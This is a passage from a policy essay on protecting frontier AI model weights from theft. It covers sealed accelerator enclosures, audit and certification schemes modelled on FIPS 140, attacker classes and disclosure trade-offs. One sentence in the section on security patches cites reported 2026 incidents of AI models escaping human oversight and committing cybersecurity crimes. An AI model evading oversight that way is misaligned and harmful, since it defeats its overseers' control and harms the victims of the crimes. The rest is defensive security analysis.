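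Another gap is that a compromised server could ask an accelerator to perform a series of permitted operations that together leak the weights. Attackers misused Adobe's signing key in a similar way, getting an HSM to sign files without stealing the key. Checking each operation separately wouldn't catch this kind of leak. The draft suggests having the accelerator also check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has examined as a whole. Either method would limit what researchers can run.

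Experts want stronger hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Confidential computing is worth using because it makes software attacks harder, but a developer shouldn't count it as tamper protection.

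### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A developer could put a sealed, tamper-responding enclosure around each accelerator, each server or a whole rack. A small enclosure has less surface to protect, but it leaves the connections between accelerators outside, so the chips must encrypt everything they exchange. A rack-sized enclosure protects those connections but has a much larger surface, with openings for power, cooling and network cables.

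Heat makes accelerators harder to enclose than HSMs. An HSM on a card can work inside resin or a plastic envelope because it uses relatively little power, but a rack of 72 accelerators at 700 watts each would produce about 50 kilowatts of heat. Air vents or coolant pipes have to pass through the enclosure, and the sensors must detect any tool inserted through these openings. Temperature sensors are also harder to set because an accelerator's temperature changes with its workload.

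Repairs are another problem. An HSM can run for years without anyone opening it, and the owner can replace the whole device if it fails. A rack contains many expensive parts that fail at different times. If opening the rack erases the weights, a technician can safely replace a part. But every repair gives an insider a chance to add something to the rack, so the developer would need to inspect it before reloading the weights.

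False alarms add up quickly in a large data center. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators and each sealed enclosure gives one false alarm every ten years. If every accelerator has its own enclosure, the data center will have about 27 false alarms a day. If each rack of 72 accelerators shares an enclosure, there will be a false alarm every two or three days, but each will stop all 72.

The damage from a false alarm depends on the response. Erasing a running copy of the weights does little lasting harm if the developer can reload them from storage. Interrupting a training run could waste hours of work by thousands of chips. Permanently disabling an accelerator would be the most expensive response, but it might be appropriate if an owner or government wants to keep the chip itself from unauthorized users.

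FIPS 140 gives little guidance on the false alarm rate, because it mainly addresses whether the module erases its keys when it should. A bank that uses a few HSMs can tolerate an occasional mistaken erasure if it has a protected backup. A developer with 100,000 accelerators would need a specification that both requires attack detection and limits false alarms.

### Proposals for sealed accelerators

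The most detailed proposals come from research on verifying how companies and countries use AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a processor that monitors an accelerator and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. A developer could use the system to show that it was following an international agreement without revealing its models.

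The likely attacker in this case is the accelerator's owner, who has unlimited time and physical access. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for checking past use, because an inspector could find out if an owner had tampered with many chips. For promises about future use, the enclosure should also permanently disable the accelerator before the owner can extract its secret keys. Weights need an enclosure that disables the accelerator too, since evidence of a theft doesn't recover them.

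Given the practical problems above, the design goals are for the enclosure to work with air and liquid cooling, rarely give false alarms, and either allow regular maintenance or let the system keep running when some parts fail. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong support from senior leaders. These design goals are for a future product, so they don't show that anyone can build an enclosure that meets them all.

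*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses two mechanisms that could help protect weights. One erases a key that the GPU needs to start up. Erasing the key would stop a thief from using the chip, but the device would still have to clear any weights in its memory. It would also be less useful against a thief who wants the weights and has other chips to run them on.

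The other mechanism uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from tiny variations in a physical object. If the object is the device's enclosure, drilling through it changes the variations, and the device can no longer produce the right key. This could protect encrypted weights in a device that is switched off, without the battery that an ordinary tamper circuit needs. A running device already has the key and the weights in memory, so it would still have to detect the drilling and erase them.

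*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also warns about the connections between a package's processor and memory chips. An attacker might take the package apart and reassemble it without damaging the chips. If a device holds only keys, a designer can often keep them inside one chip, but weights have to move constantly between memory and processor, so the protection must cover the connection too.

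None of these designs is likely to be widespread soon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that replacing the old chips in advanced AI development would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

A developer protecting only one enclave could move faster because it would need new chips only for that enclave. It could also add an enclosure to existing accelerators instead of waiting for a new chip. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may find added parts easier to separate from the accelerator, and that the chips need protection until the enclosure is added. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so they may have to start with added enclosures and rely heavily on guarded buildings.

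## Whether a validation program would work for model weights

The argument for a public validation program for model weights is that FIPS 140 worked for cryptographic keys, so a similar program should work for weights. The version below combines claims from several authors, who may not accept all of it.

1. Public grades let buyers and regulators ask for a defined level of security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal regulation, argues that regulators can't set requirements without a common scale.
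2. Independent testing makes a developer's claims credible. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, hold this view because companies in other industries have a poor record of checking themselves.
3. A purchasing rule makes vendors take part. Federal agencies did this for FIPS 140 by refusing unvalidated modules, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules for AI.
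4. The tests track real security. NIST drew this conclusion from its early laboratory figures.
5. A program for weights can meet the same conditions. Brundage and colleagues call outside audits of AI safety and security "both achievable and urgently needed," although they propose audits of whole companies rather than FIPS-style certificates.
6. Governments should therefore set up such a program.

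For cryptographic modules, the record supports the claims about grades, laboratories and purchasing fairly well. There is less evidence that the tests reflect real security, and that evidence is older. Most of the objections are about applying the module precedent to model weights.

### Turning attacker classes into requirements

A grade is useful to a buyer only if everyone agrees on what it requires. RAND defined SL3 by the attackers it should stop and offered its list of measures only as a benchmark, so if a contract required SL3, the developer and the auditor could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had reached it. Someone would first have to turn the level into requirements that an auditor can check.

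Such a list has drawbacks of its own. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles, such as a duty to keep AI systems safe and secure. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to developers what is required, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules over time. This recommendation assumes that many safety practices are still new and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them.

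That assumption fits some levels better than others. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of ordinary security measures. A rule requiring every employee to log in with a hardware security key will probably still make sense in three years. The experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5, and some of the hardware for SL5 doesn't exist yet. A detailed checklist for those levels could commit developers to expensive mistakes.

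### Auditors in place of laboratories

A developer can't send its data centers and staff to a laboratory the way a vendor sends a module, so auditors would have to visit, read internal records and interview employees. How much they learn depends on the access the developer gives them, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to grade how reliable an audit is.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

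A certificate for weights would probably need both an SL, which grades the security, and an AAL, which grades the audit, for example "SL3 requirements met, AAL-1." Otherwise, a developer could pay for a shallow audit and advertise the same grade as a rival that had opened all its records to auditors.

Vendors pay FIPS 140 laboratories too, but unlike a laboratory with dozens of customers, an auditor whose only customers are two AI developers can't afford to lose one. To limit this pressure, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit companies listed in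 the US.

Auditors also add to the risk of theft, because spies have reason to target anyone who knows where a developer's defenses are weak. The developer can limit this risk by showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises. An auditor can check who is able to copy the weights without being able to copy them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, considers outside evaluation of the models themselves, which can require deeper access. It still recommends that security concerns not stop the evaluations that matter for safety.

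Developers accept outside assessment in principle, with limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, states in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. This position is compatible with a validation program, since FIPS 140 also leaves the design and most of the testing to the vendor.

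### Purchasing rules, laws and voluntary pledges

The purchasing rule would be weaker for AI models because only a handful of companies develop the leading ones. The CMVP has validated more than 5,000 modules, so an agency that rejects an unvalidated encryption product can usually buy another. Leading AI developers know that an agency that rejected one of them would lose one of the few top models.

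Customers also have less reason to care about the security of weights than about that of cryptographic modules. An agency loses its own secrets if its module leaks a key, but may lose nothing if a foreign state copies the weights behind an AI service it uses. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm a compromise could do, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't. But Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win cautious customers and get insurance. That is plausible where the risk is a leak of customers' data, but less so where it is the public harm that stolen weights could cause.

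A law could replace the purchasing rule. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 1, 2028, developers of the most advanced models will need an independent compliance audit every year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that earns $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Losing the whole federal market, as a vendor of unvalidated cryptography does, would usually cost a company more.

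The Illinois law requires each developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law creates demand for auditors, but it sets no scale for grading security. Each developer writes its own framework, so two companies could probably comply with very different levels of security.

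At the federal level, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that six companies made voluntary commitments in September 2026 that include independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so the auditors may be hired before those standards exist. The audits have no completion deadline. The commitments concern model safety in general and don't guarantee that the auditors will examine weight security.

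Others want binding rules. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed mandatory safety standards with continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

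*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* comes closest to proposing a graded scheme. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and several other agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and would check, among other things, that the safeguards protect each model from theft. The agencies would have to publish the levels within six months. That looks optimistic, because NIST took almost eighteen years to replace FIPS 140-2, although a first version of the levels could be much rougher than a FIPS standard.

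Embedding examiners at each developer is practical because there are few developers. Ten examiners at each of six companies would make a staff of 60, whereas the same approach would be impractical for thousands of cryptographic modules. The proposal is modeled on bank regulators, who already embed examiners in the largest banks. So although the small market is a good argument against competing laboratories, it is a weak argument against outside examination.

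### What a test could show

Outside testers would probably find security mistakes at AI developers, as the FIPS 140 laboratories did in many modules. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK and US government institutes that test AI models before release found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Those tests concerned how the models behave, but there is no obvious reason to expect fewer mistakes in a developer's security.

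It is much harder to show that a developer would withstand a particular class of attacker. Suppose ten testers spend two months (20 person-months) trying to steal the weights. The table compares this with the largest operation in RAND's attacker classes, taking "several months" to mean four months and "years" to mean two years.

| Level | Attacker | Person-months | Compared with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
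| SL3 | 10 people for four months | 40 | 2 times as much |
| SL4 | 100 people for a year | 1,200 | 60 times as much |
| SL5 | 1,000 people for two years | 24,000 | 1,200 times as much |

At SL3, testers can compensate for spending fewer person-months than a real attacker, because they get the design, the code and an employee's login under RAND's benchmark. At SL5, no realistic test can approach the attacker's effort. Counting person-months also leaves out the unpublished software flaws a state knows about and its existing access to telephone networks and suppliers.

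Nevo proposes that the government do the testing. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins. This would narrow the gap in skill, since commercial testers can't reproduce some of the techniques states use. But Nevo also wants developers to fix critical findings quickly. An agency that uses its best unpublished flaw in an exercise may then lose it to a fix, so it has a reason to hold back the methods that SL5 is supposed to stop.

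A single failed attack is also weak evidence, because an operation with a 30 percent chance of success still fails 70 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that attacks of a certain kind succeed less than 10 percent of the time, a developer would need about 29 independent failures in a row. At four exercises a year, that would take more than seven years, and both the defenses and the attackers will have changed by then. A successful attack shows immediately that the developer has not reached the level, so government exercises are much better for revoking a grade than for justifying one.

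A pass mark can also draw effort away from real threats. Unmitigated Risk describes buyers of cryptographic devices who check for the certificate but don't examine the startup code. An AI developer could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If auditors counted locked doors and validated encryptors but couldn't measure resistance to bribery well, the developer would tend to spend its security budget on doors and encryptors, even though RAND's experts thought states would find bribery easier than breaking the hardware.

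Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. This would make an audit harder to game but less consistent than FIPS 140 validation, which relies on a fixed list of tests. A scheme could use a fixed list for the minimum requirements and add a period of open-ended attack. RAND's benchmarks combine the two, but nobody has settled what result in the open-ended part should count as a failure.

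### A data center that changes every day

A FIPS 140 certificate covers one version of a module, but data centers aren't released in versions. Suppose a developer makes 200 changes a day to the systems around its weights, and one in 1,000 matters for security, which works out to one important change every five days. OpenSSL waited about eight months for one of its updated certificates. If the developer waited as long, it would make nearly 50 more important changes before the CMVP or its equivalent approved the first.

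Brundage and colleagues would divide the work by how fast things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving things, such as management and safety culture, at long intervals, while software would monitor configurations continuously. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might find that no more than 20 people can copy the weights. If a 21st person gets permission, the finding lapses that day.

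Hardware could supply some of the evidence. The draft SL5 standard requires accelerators to prove which firmware they started with, and requires developers to check these proofs continuously and keep a log that shows tampering. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Even with real chips, such a check would show only that approved code is running, and wouldn't detect flaws in that code or physical security lapses such as a door left propped open by an employee.

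Security patches make the problem more urgent. Nevo expects attackers to quickly use new AI tools against existing weaknesses, while defenders lose time to evaluations and approvals. The ARI letter cites incidents in 2026 in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. These incidents make Nevo's forecast more credible, but neither source measures how much time defenders would have to patch. If Nevo is right, a validation program that delayed patches by months would be dangerous.

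A program for weights could avoid the delay by assessing how the developer patches. It might require the developer to fix a critical flaw within 48 hours and have someone check the fix afterward. The developer would then lose its certificate for patching late, whereas under FIPS 140 a customer who patches at once tends to be left with an unvalidated module.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. This problem is probably less severe for weight security than for model behavior, because even if a new model acts in ways nobody has learned to test, its weights are still a large file that somebody could copy.

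### What to publish

Each FIPS 140 certificate comes with a public security policy. An equivalent document for a data center could help a thief, particularly if it described the guards' routines or the limits on outgoing data. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to publish much of their documentation on risks but allow them to leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see those details. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest a redacted public report and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

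Most of what the public needs to know is harmless to publish. A buyer or regulator should know which sites and models the audit covered, which attackers it considered, who carried it out, when it expires and, most importantly, what it excluded. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and a grade that left this out would mislead people. Disclosing that exclusion would give a thief little help, because a capable thief would try bribery anyway.

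Whether to publish the grade itself is harder to decide. Criminals could use a public list showing one developer at SL2 and the others at SL3 to choose their first target, but the list would also put more pressure on the weakest developer to improve than anything else in the program. A regulator could give a developer a few months to improve before publishing a low grade, just as security researchers often give companies time to fix a flaw before disclosing it.

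Secrecy also has drawbacks. Unmitigated Risk points out that manufacturers often encrypt HSM firmware with a key shared across a product line. An attacker who recovers the key can read more of the code than customers and independent researchers can. Similarly, an AI developer that hides everything about its security may keep the details from people who would report problems, while a foreign intelligence service gets them from an employee.

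### Three other models

The Common Criteria, the international scheme under which evaluators certified the SanDisk drive and Infineon's chips, rates resistance by attack potential. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Under the scheme's general scoring table, an attack scores 25 if it needs a month (4 points), an expert (6), sensitive design information (7), access that is moderately difficult to get (4) and specialized equipment (4). A product whose easiest attack scores 25 or more gets the highest rating. If someone later publishes the method, a proficient person might need only a week and no inside information, which would lower the score to 12, and the product would then resist only the weakest class of attacker.

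This is closer to RAND's approach than anything in FIPS 140 is, and it would suit an accelerator or a sealed enclosure. But the top categories for time and expertise are "more than six months" and "multiple experts," so an attack that needs ten experts gets the same points as one that needs 1,000. The scale reaches its maximum well below SL5. Evaluators also missed EUCLEAK in about 80 evaluations, so a high rating depends on their thinking of the right attack.

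The NSA approves equipment that protects classified information, including the Type 1 encryptors that the SL5 draft considers as an alternative to FIPS 140 Level 3. Its evaluators have a large advantage over any commercial laboratory because the agency itself attacks such equipment and so knows how states do it. But the detailed criteria and results are mostly secret, so foreign customers and the public would have to trust the NSA's conclusions without being able to check them, which many would hesitate to do after Dual_EC_DRBG. The agency would also need enough staff to examine a whole AI developer, which is far more work than approving an encryptor.

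Government accreditation of secure facilities is the best match for a data center because it applies to places. US intelligence agencies build secure rooms under the directive ICD 705, and a government official must accredit each room before it can be used for the most sensitive classified information. The rules cover construction, locks, alarms and electromagnetic emissions from equipment. For instance, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if classified material is stored in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

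Thiergart and colleagues' draft adopts much of ICD 705 for SL5. Its protected areas need walls, floors and ceilings without gaps, and may have no windows unless a safety code requires them. But the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the areas, instead of a government official. The draft lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

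The choice may have a practical reason, since government accreditation exists for classified information and a private company's weights are normally not classified. A competent security officer can also tell whether a wall has a gap. But if a failed inspection would delay a training run by a month, the officer has to report bad news to the people who pay the officer's salary. An outside inspector could check the same wall against the same rules without that pressure.

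Self-certification could still be a sensible first phase, as manufacturers' written statements were under FIPS 140-1. But NIST set the dates for the later phases in advance, and the SL5 draft has no such timetable.

### Features that could be borrowed separately

Several features of FIPS 140 would work alone, so a developer or regulator could adopt them without copying the whole standard. Some of them need no new institution.

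The lowest-rating rule is the easiest to adopt. An auditor could rate a developer separately on its networks, buildings, staff, suppliers and hardware, and report the lowest result as the overall level. The same rule should apply to every copy of the weights. If the main data center reaches SL4 but a cloud provider running the same model reaches only SL2, the weights have SL2 protection. Developers could already apply this rule to their own public claims. The public version of an auditor's report should perhaps omit the ratings for individual areas, which a FIPS 140 certificate includes, because they would show a thief which defense is weakest.

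A public security policy needs only a common format. Its most useful part would be a plain statement of what the auditor examined, equivalent to the cryptographic boundary in FIPS 140. The USB drives that unlocked without a password show what can go wrong when customers don't know where that boundary is. For weights, the statement should specify whether the audit covered backups, older versions and copies held by partners.

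Accredited auditors take longer to establish because somebody must first write requirements for them to test against, and an accrediting body must then be able to recognize a competent auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a program with several tiers and endorsements for specialties. The endorsements would help because few firms are good at both physical security and AI software. NVLAP already accredits the FIPS 140 laboratories and could in principle add a program for weights, though it would need assessors who understand data centers.

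Expiry dates are simple, but five years would be far too long, because a developer may replace its accelerators, its buildings and much of its staff in that time. A year between audits, as in Illinois, seems a more reasonable maximum, with findings lapsing sooner if the conditions they depend on no longer hold. A buyer should also be able to tell whether a grade expired because the auditor found a problem or because nobody has repeated the audit.

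Validated components could serve as a minimum even if no one ever certifies a whole developer. Encryptors, HSMs and accelerators have many buyers and fixed versions, like the products FIPS 140 was designed for. A developer could extend the SL5 draft's Level 3 requirement for network encryptors to the modules that encrypt backups and transported disks. For accelerators, the laboratories would need new tests for erasing weights from memory and for false alarms. Nevo suggests that the government create specialized testbeds for attacking AI hardware, and the new tests could be developed there.
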